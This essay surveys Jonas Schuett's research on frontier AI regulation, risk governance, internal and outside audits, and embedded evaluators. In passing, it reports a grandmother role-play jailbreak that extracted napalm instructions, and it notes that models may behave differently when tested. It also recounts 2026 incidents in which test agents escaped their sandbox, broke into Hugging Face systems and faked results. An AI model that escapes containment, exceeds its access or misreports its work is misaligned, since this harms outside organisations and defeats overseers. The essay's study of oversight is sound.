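# Jonas Schuett on risk management and safety practices at frontier AI companies

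## Jonas Schuett's career and the 2023 case for regulating frontier AI

Jonas Schuett is a legal scholar who studies how the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence manage the dangers it poses to society. He leads the Risk Management Team at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. In much of his work, he examines what AI companies can borrow from banking, nuclear power, aviation and other industries that have managed serious risks for decades. He published as Jonas Schuett up to 2024 and now publishes as Jonas Freund.

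He has a law degree from Heidelberg University and a doctorate in law from Goethe University Frankfurt. According to the OECD's profile *Jonas Schuett*, before joining GovAI he was an expert adviser on AI at the UK Cabinet Office, a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and a policy intern at Google DeepMind. He now sits on LawAI's board and on an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. He also regularly advises frontier AI companies and governments, according to GovAI's profile *Jonas Freund*. The advisory work gives him a view of company practice that few outside scholars have, but it also gives him working relationships with firms whose conduct he assesses.

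Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The concern here is harm to society, whereas corporate risk managers usually worry about harm to the company. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a major cyberattack. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks as its models grow more capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, published their first frameworks in 2023 and 2024.

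### The 2023 white paper

In July 2023, when no such framework yet existed, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that voluntary measures by AI companies would not be enough and that governments would have to intervene. Schuett played a modest part in the paper, as one of 24 authors and not among the six listed first and credited with setting its direction. According to an authorship note, those listed do not necessarily endorse every claim. He had a larger share in GovAI's short summary, which he published with Anderljung and Trager under the same main title.

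The authors did not think the models of 2023 could do severe harm on the scale they had in mind, but they thought the next generation might. They included the word "could" in their definition of frontier AI because many of the precautions they wanted come before anyone knows what a model can do.

Ordinary product regulation works when a product has known uses. An inspector can test it before sale, a sector regulator can supervise the hospitals or power stations that use it, and the maker can recall it if something goes wrong. Anderljung and colleagues described three features of frontier AI that make these safeguards less effective.

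They called one of them the unexpected capabilities problem. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's overall error rate will fall as they add data and computing power, but particular skills are harder to forecast. Researchers had seen abilities such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi improve abruptly as models grew. Some researchers doubted that these jumps were real, a dispute the paper covers in an appendix. The argument doesn't depend on the jumps, because users also discover new abilities in finished models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a later article by Anderljung and Korinek (2024) for the legal site Lawfare, gives the example of GPT-3, which had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone found that asking it to think step by step made it much better at solving problems. Further training on specialised data, or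 access to tools such as a search engine, can have a similar effect. A model's abilities may therefore grow after it is tested at the point of sale, and rules for a few sensitive sectors don't cover the users whom nobody foresaw.

The deployment safety problem arises partly because developers cannot specify exactly what they want a model to do or reliably make it do that. As a safeguard, they train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023, one user obtained instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a deceased grandmother telling a bedtime story. Whether an output is harmful also often depends on context that the developer cannot see. A company's communications office and a propagandist could use the same paragraph of persuasive text, so no developer can build the distinction between them into the model in advance.

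Developers cannot recall AI capabilities once they have spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Capabilities spread when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), when a rival reproduces the result, or when somebody steals the files. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had trained a model that outperformed it. The authors cautioned that their examples were not necessarily typical, and none involved a model capable of mass harm. The examples are good evidence that AI capabilities spread quickly, but the claim that those capabilities would one day be dangerous was a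 forecast.

### Standards, visibility and licences

The authors proposed three building blocks for regulation. First, government, industry, academics and civil society would develop safety standards together and revise them often, and the standards could later become binding law. Second, disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protections would give regulators visibility into AI development. Third, there would be a mechanism to make companies comply.

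Schuett and his co-authors described increasingly strict ways to secure compliance. Companies might certify themselves voluntarily. A supervisory authority might publish the names of offenders, fine them or, in egregious cases, bar them from the market. The strictest option was licensing, under which a company would need government permission to release a frontier model widely and possibly to train one at all. A licence for release would resemble the approval that a drug needs before sale. They suggested licensing development too because thieves can take a model before its release, and because companies use models internally well before the public sees them. They compared a development licence with the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States. However, they thought licensing would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence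 of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

As for the standards themselves, a developer would at minimum assess each model's risks, using dangerous capability evaluations and tests of how reliably the model does what its users and developer intend. Outside experts would scrutinise the model. The results would then decide how the company released it, on a scale with four steps:

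- A model with no assessed severe risk, such as a chatbot that answers schoolroom biology questions, would need no extra restrictions.
- Where testing found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, the developer would watch the model closely for a period, perhaps twelve months.
- A model that could help design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users.
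- A model able to design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should stay unreleased, under guard against theft, and the developer should consider deleting it.

After release the company would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for instance every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model.

### Objections and replies

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom the paper thanks for feedback, published the fullest attack on it within days. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. Requiring models to be safe will therefore push developers to keep them private and sell access through a narrow, filtered service, while a few people inside those companies still have the unrestricted version. If AI became as powerful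 as the authors feared, Howard argued, that gap in power would be more dangerous than the misuse regulation was meant to prevent, and everyone outside would have reason to steal a model or secretly train one. He also argued that a licensing board would make it harder for newcomers to compete and would attract lobbyists seeking to influence it. Howard preferred rules on risky uses, liability for those who cause harm, and openly available models that let many people work on defences.

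The white paper already listed concentration of power and regulatory capture among the possible side effects of regulation, and Anderljung and Korinek conceded in 2024 that heavier burdens on leading developers might concentrate the market. They proposed subsidizing smaller players and using antitrust law against abuse of market power. They added that the rules would apply only to the few firms able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. On whether to regulate AI's use or its development, they pointed to aviation, where regulators approve the aircraft and also set rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers.

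These replies address the cost of compliance better than Howard's main point. A subsidy may help a small company get a licence, but it does nothing about the difference between those who hold an unrestricted model and everyone else. Howard's alternative, liability, also falls short because it works only after the fact and against people a court can reach, while the white paper is about harms too large to compensate and about criminals and hostile states.

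Howard also observed that many of the authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. According to the paper's list of affiliations, seven of the 24 were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, including three of the leading six, and an eighth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion of these ties "healthy" and asked readers to take little for granted. That is candid, though disclosing a bias does not remove it. The companies also had mixed interests, since licensing would have cost them money and limited their freedom but made it harder for others to catch up.

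Anderljung and colleagues largely agreed with critics about their definition of frontier AI, stating that it was too imprecise for law. A company needs to know before training whether the rules will apply, but only tests on the finished model can show whether it is dangerous. Regulators could instead cover any model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train, and the authors offered 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an example. Such a threshold is simple and objective, and companies can check it in advance. But it becomes outdated as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, and someone could take an open model from just below the threshold and train it further. Some of the authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty, as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, regardless of the danger.

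Schuett had already worked on legal definition: his publications on LawAI's page *Jonas Freund* include a 2021 article on the scope of AI regulations. Others have since proposed different approaches. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the company, with total yearly spending on AI research or computing power as a possible trigger. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examined drug-style approval and concluded that it would fit frontier AI poorly if applied simplistically.

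Some readers who feared catastrophe from AI thought the proposals too weak. They complained that the paper was noncommittal on licensing, had little on government oversight of training runs and nothing on when a company should halt one, and presented naming offenders as a serious sanction against firms that might endanger everyone. Anderljung answered that he favoured stronger versions, with prior approval for releases and ideally for the riskiest training runs. He attributed the mildness to the breadth of the coalition, and thought agreement among so many organisations was worth the compromise. His article with Korinek supports this explanation. The two called for a new federal regulator and said that companies should have to prove the riskiest systems safe enough, as makers of aircraft and medicines do.

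### When to state a goal and when to prescribe a practice

The white paper left open how detailed the law should be. Schuett was the lead author of a chapter for an Oxford handbook that took up that question, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The chapter compares principles, which state goals (for example, that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure), with rules, which prescribe conduct (for example, that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol). Rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking; the chapter cites Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. Principles adapt better and leave companies free to invent safer methods, but they are vague and cost more to enforce. Most requirements fall somewhere between the two, and Schuett and his colleagues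 wanted lawmakers to decide how specific to make each one separately.

How specific a requirement should be depends, in their view, on whether experts understand the risk and know what conduct would reduce it. If experts do not, a detailed rule may compel useless work or miss the danger. A strong need for legal certainty favours rules. A gap between the company's interests and the public's generally does too, since a company may read a vague duty in its own favour. For frontier AI, the authors were unsure whether such a gap favours rules, because a company that would bend a principle might also exploit loopholes in a rule. Who should fill in the detail (the legislature, a regulator or a standards body) is a separate question, and the answer depends on which of them has the expertise, can update the text quickly and can be trusted with the task.

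Schuett and his co-authors applied these questions to nine safety practices from a UK government paper and favored principles for most of them for the time being. For instance, a law could require every frontier developer to have a safety framework, but should not yet dictate the capability levels that trigger extra precautions, because the science of evaluation was young and experts disagreed about which safeguards were adequate. Reporting was an exception, because a regulator could already list the information that developers must hand over.

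Principles of this kind would amount to self-regulation if nobody checked how companies interpreted them. The authors therefore paired them with close oversight by regulators and independent third parties, and suggested that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. They expected the regime to become more rule-based as good practices emerged and governments hired experts. Their main historical example, American nuclear regulation, moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The authors noted that nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, whereas AI regulators know less. The case for starting with principles therefore depends heavily on their assumption that regulators can judge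 a company's safety measures before they are able to design them. It is considerably weaker if governments are slow to learn how to judge those measures.

Schuett had worked on a principle of this kind before, in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which analysed Article 9 of the EU's then draft AI Act. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category defined by use, to run a risk management system. Schuett proposed clarifying that providers must reduce risks to individuals and society as well as to themselves. The technical standards meant to flesh out Article 9 were still unfinished in December 2025, according to *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025). The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July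 2026).

### Frontier AI law in late 2026

Several of the 2023 proposals now have counterparts in law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance, and its Safety and Security chapter covers these models. The European Commission alone enforces this part of the Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

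Even in the EU, regulators have only partial visibility into AI incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how the Act's definition of a serious incident fits frontier models poorly, so companies may not have to report an event that causes no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close part of this gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

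In the United States, the states have acted first. California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as the first state law to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year and begins in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

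| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
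| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's RAISE Act included an audit requirement when it was introduced, but legislators removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law still lets the new state office write further reporting rules, which leaves room for the shift from principles to rules that Schuett and his co-authors expected.

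The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* identifies a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its model, and then uses a revenue test to limit the heaviest duties to large companies. It defines a safety framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and lets the company choose how to meet that goal.

None of these laws, in Europe or the three states, requires developers to hold a licence. The Illinois audit is also narrower than the scrutiny proposed in the 2023 white paper, which called for outside experts to test the model. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with the statute, including its duty to follow its own framework. The resemblance between the white paper and the statutes does not show that one led to the other. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims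 to mitigate risks*, traces the Illinois law to the California and New York bills.

The state laws may not last in their present form. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. OpenAI has endorsed the emerging state model as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

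## Three lines of defense, internal audit and outside assessors

At AI companies, it is often unclear who is responsible for managing the risks of the company's models, and researchers, lawyers and policy staff may each assume that somebody else is. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed borrowing a scheme that most listed companies already use. The scheme divides risk management among those who run an activity, those who support and challenge them, and independent internal auditors.

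The origins of the three lines model are unclear. Theories trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, suggested something similar in 1999, and the name was in print by 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread risk management failures had helped cause. Regulators began recommending it to banks and paid more attention to the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

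### Who would do what at an AI company

The first line is the people who build the models and products. They identify risks, estimate how likely and severe each one is (partly through dangerous capability evaluations), reduce them and report the remaining risks to the board. Responsibility starts with the research lead or product manager and rises through middle managers to the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer. Schuett advised against splitting it between executives at the top, because shared responsibility is easily diluted.

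A risk management team and a legal and compliance team make up the second line. They give the builders specialist help, such as procedures, training and legal advice, and monitor and challenge their work. A chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process. Lawyers who make the decisions, rather than advise on them, belong to the first line. Schuett thought companies should generally avoid giving the second-line role to their existing safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

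Internal audit, the third line, is independent of management, checks whether risk management works and reports to the board. Internal auditors interview staff, sit in on meetings and review policies, and they can hire outsiders to test a system. The board needs them because its non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

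For example, a product team might add a filter to a chatbot to block requests for help with cyberattacks, but test it only in English and overlook that it works much less well in other languages. In Schuett's sample organisation chart, the product team should catch this itself, since it is responsible for finding out how its safeguards fail. The risk management team should also have supplied a test procedure that covers other languages, and should ask how the product team arrived at its results. If the risk management team discovers the weakness, the chief risk officer can press the chief technology officer to fix it and inform the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

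But the risk management team may see only the results that the product team chose to send. The chief risk officer then tells the board, in good faith, that the filter works. Internal auditors can find the problem without suspecting language beforehand. They can compare the test plan with company policy, talk to the engineers and hire outsiders to attack the filter. They learn that no one is required to test in other languages, and the chief audit executive tells the board's audit committee that the reassuring figure is unreliable and that figures for other products may be too. Management still has to repair the filter, but the board now knows enough to insist on it and can replace executives who refuse.

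### Arguments and objections

Schuett argued that the model would close gaps in coverage. Two teams may each believe that the other is handling a risk, or nobody may be responsible for a diffuse risk. He cited the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, against the objection that such gaps are rare or concern only minor risks. The database has numerous entries, some classed as severe, and he argued that gaps in coverage plausibly contributed to at least a few. He admitted that this was speculation because there was no public data on the point. He also considered the objection that able and willing staff matter more than an organisation chart, and answered that a company needs both.

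Another argument, which Schuett considered one of the strongest, was that internal auditors would find practices that look good on paper but do not work. For example, a company might rely on a single list of risks or forget that people will deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. Companies could reply that they already take great care when the stakes are high. Schuett answered that this may be true in obvious cases but not in less obvious ones, citing Anthropic's account of the trouble it had evaluating its models. Some companies might also say they already have staff who do the job of internal auditors. To his knowledge, those staff had other main duties and were not independent of management.

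Schuett's remaining argument for internal audit was that it would keep the board better informed. Outside auditors could also inform the board, but he thought that they might lack context, that companies might not want to share sensitive information with them, and that their audits usually captured a single moment. He therefore wanted external audit to complement internal audit, not replace it. Critics in other industries complain that internal auditors intervene too late and side with the managers they should be watching. Schuett took this criticism seriously but attributed the problems to how companies set up internal audit and whom they hire.

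Criticisms from finance go further. Arndorfer and Minto, writing in 2015, found that companies had often rewarded risk-takers for making profits but not for avoiding losses. The staff meant to challenge them were not independent enough of the business and lacked the expertise. Others think that several layers of control create a false sense of security because each layer relies on the others, or that the extra layers are slow and expensive. Schuett acknowledged these shortcomings but did not think they discredited the whole model. His view that the model's success depends on implementation is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test, since any failure can be blamed on poor implementation.

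The first two criticisms seem especially relevant to AI companies. These companies compete to release models quickly, and few people outside the research teams understand the models well enough to challenge those teams.

### Wide adoption, thin evidence

Surveys show that the model is widespread. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it, though that figure excludes anyone who had not heard of the model. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% reported using it, rising to 96% among those at financial institutions. All the respondents were auditors, who have a central role in the model.

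Schuett found no high-quality study that established whether the three lines model reduces risk. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, but that is little evidence about harm to society. There is somewhat more research on internal audit alone. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions of risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better detection of fraud.

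Schuett treated the scandals that the three lines of defense model failed to prevent as weak evidence against it, and its continuing popularity as weak evidence in its favour. He attributed the lack of research on its effectiveness to the fact that researchers cannot easily assign companies at random to different structures, every company implements the model differently, and scholars have an incentive to study profits. Even good studies of banks might not apply to AI companies, which do more research and whose products create a broader range of risks. He described his own case for the model as mostly theoretical and asked others to test it.

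### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) develops internal audit, the part of the model with the most evidence behind it. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report.

Much of the paper concerns the tests AI companies rely on. Developers may leave some capabilities untested, and laboratory results may not predict behaviour in the real world. The people who run the tests often also built the model and want to release it. Most tests measure only what a model does, not why, which becomes a serious problem if models learn to behave differently when tested. Internal auditors could question the choice of tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

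They could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

Schuett used OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 to illustrate the board's need for information. Directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. After an outcry, he returned and several directors left. Schuett did not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. He also suggested that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, who might trust a unit outside the management chain and could do so without sending dangerous information outside the company. He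 noted that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

Schuett acknowledged in the paper that internal audit has drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thought internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. If an audit team is independent only on paper, senior managers can influence it. Few people know both AI and auditing, so a company would have to train auditors in AI, AI specialists in auditing, or both. As in the 2023 white paper, he did not want to rely on companies to act voluntarily.

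He left open how a company should set up the function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what the auditors should cover, how much technical information they need, whether to employ them or bring them in from outside, and how often they should report. It also presents internal audit as a way for companies to meet their risk assessment duties under the EU's code of practice.

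### Which companies have these structures

When Schuett checked their public filings, the large technology companies all seemed to have internal audit functions, but he thought these often neglected AI's risks to society. The specialised developers seemed to have fewer such structures. In the 2024 revision of the internal audit paper, Schuett wrote that frontier developers did not seem to have a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or a board risk committee. He relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have such structures under other names.

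Some partial equivalents exist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example of a senior employee responsible for safety. Its examples of oversight bodies are OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

| Company | Structure | Nearest role in the three lines model |
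|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief risk officer, with a narrower remit |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Oversight of the board |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board risk committee |
| Microsoft, Alphabet | Internal audit function | Internal audit, with AI's risks to society often neglected as of 2023 |

None of the Anthropic or OpenAI bodies in this table is an internal audit function. An oversight committee still needs someone independent to tell it whether management's reports are accurate.

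### Four levels of outside audit

Outside auditors could supply some of that information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a scale for stating how much confidence an audit deserves. Schuett is one of 48 authors, and the paper says that being listed does not mean agreeing with every claim.

They argue that an accurate audit of one part of a company can still give a false picture of the whole. Testing a well-protected public chatbot reveals little about an experimental model that staff use internally with fewer restrictions, and securing a product doesn't help if thieves can copy the underlying model from a poorly guarded server. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) therefore rise as auditors see more of the company and take less on trust.

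| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Readiness, estimated January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through an external interface, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems with safeguards removed, internal records, staff across several departments | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
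| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even if a company is determined to cheat, and could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

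Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Training a leading model costs much more than this, so access and a shortage of qualified auditors are likely to be harder constraints than money.

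### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and seven co-authors, with Schuett listed last, propose embedded assessments as a more immediate step. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The proposal focuses on AI agents that developers use internally, because testing a finished model through an external interface reveals little about how the company supervises those agents.

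The first such assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that would have been very hard to spot without knowing the company's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR's published account does not mention any test of what happens after the monitors raise an alarm, or any formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

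The second followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. Thousands of agents had coordinated through a message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days to understand the agents' behaviour.

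They had planned to spend two days. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, far more than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of its scope and terms.

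METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The OpenAI investigators could not run the models involved. METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing.

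Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but did not expressly commit to making it ongoing.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover at least three subjects: how well a company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. Assessments should be continuous, because a company's systems can change within weeks. There are precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks.

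The evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and it would have to publish its response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a named senior employee and then to the board or another oversight body. The authors also want evaluators to be able to take concerns to government if the company's own bodies fail to act, although they doubt that companies will readily accept this while assessments remain voluntary.

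This proposal answers the objections to outside auditors that Schuett raised in 2023. Evaluators who work alongside staff can learn the context, company laptops and supervised rooms protect confidential information, and a permanent presence lets evaluators observe the company over time rather than at a single moment. Outsiders can also publish what they find, which internal auditors normally cannot. In the three lines model, a warning from internal audit goes to the board, and if the directors accept the danger, the public may never hear of it, even when the people at risk are outside the company.

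Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may adopt the company's outlook, much as internal auditors can come under management's influence. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job at the company or a competitor, and having outside colleagues review their findings. They also want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. Even with these measures, evaluators would have no right to enter a company, unlike the nuclear and banking inspectors. They would need an invitation from the company, which negotiates the terms.

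## The 2023 expert survey and the review of risk assessment techniques

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from the spring of 2023 that asked experts about 50 practices for "AGI labs", including internal and outside audits. AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers applied the term to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and included Microsoft and Meta because those two companies do similar research. Best practices for such companies had not yet emerged, and the researchers wanted to learn which proposals already had broad support so that companies, standards bodies and lawmakers could build on them.

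### Design and results

The authors selected 92 experts, judging expertise by publications and positions at relevant organisations, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey contained 30 compulsory and 20 optional statements, each saying that AGI labs should do something. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or answered "I don't know". The authors drew the statements from what individual labs already did or planned, the literature and discussions with colleagues.

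Respondents supported nearly all the practices. The mean rating was 1.39, and on average 85.2% agreed with a practice while 4.6% disagreed. Five practices had the highest agreement, at 98% each. Risk assessment before release and dangerous capability evaluations both averaged 1.9. Third-party model audits, safety restrictions on how people can use a released model, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, all averaged 1.8. Pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities averaged 1.6.

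The structures Schuett recommends in his own papers scored about as high as the average practice. A chief risk officer and a board risk committee each scored 1.4, and internal audit scored 1.3. One respondent suggested adding the three lines of defense model to the list.

The least popular practice was notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model (0.4). It was the only one without majority support. About 42% of respondents agreed with it, and most of the rest were neutral or didn't know. The next lowest was avoiding jumps in capability, meaning not releasing a model much more capable than any existing one (0.6). It attracted the most disagreement of any practice, 16.2%, but that was only six of the 37 people who answered.

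Survey respondents gave a lukewarm 1.0 to treating internal deployment like external release, with a risk assessment before employees start using a model. That rating now looks too low, given the 2026 incidents with models that companies were testing or using internally.

Enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling all kinds of risk, also scored 1.0, and 25.5% of respondents answered "I don't know". The authors blamed their wording, which cited two frameworks that many respondents had probably never heard of. A similarly phrased statement about information security standards scored 1.5, so unfamiliarity with risk management is a likely explanation. If so, the low score is weak evidence about the practice itself, but it suggests that in 2023 many AI safety specialists knew little about the field Schuett was borrowing from.

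For comparisons between groups, the authors had 25 respondents from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society.

| Mean agreement | All | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.39 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before release | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify a government body before release | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
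| Notify people whom the model will affect badly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify other labs before release | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Overall, lab staff agreed with the practices significantly more than the other two groups did, but no single practice showed a significant difference. The overall test treated every rating as a separate observation, but one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the test makes the difference look more certain than it is. Lab staff were less keen than others on notifying governments and on pausing (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else), and keener on scrutiny by other labs. This pattern would fit their employers' interests, but with groups this small it could also be due to chance.

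### What the survey can show

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper in 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the paper highly and discloses a minor conflict of interest in one of the evaluations. Despite these ratings, the criticisms limit what anyone can conclude from the high percentages.

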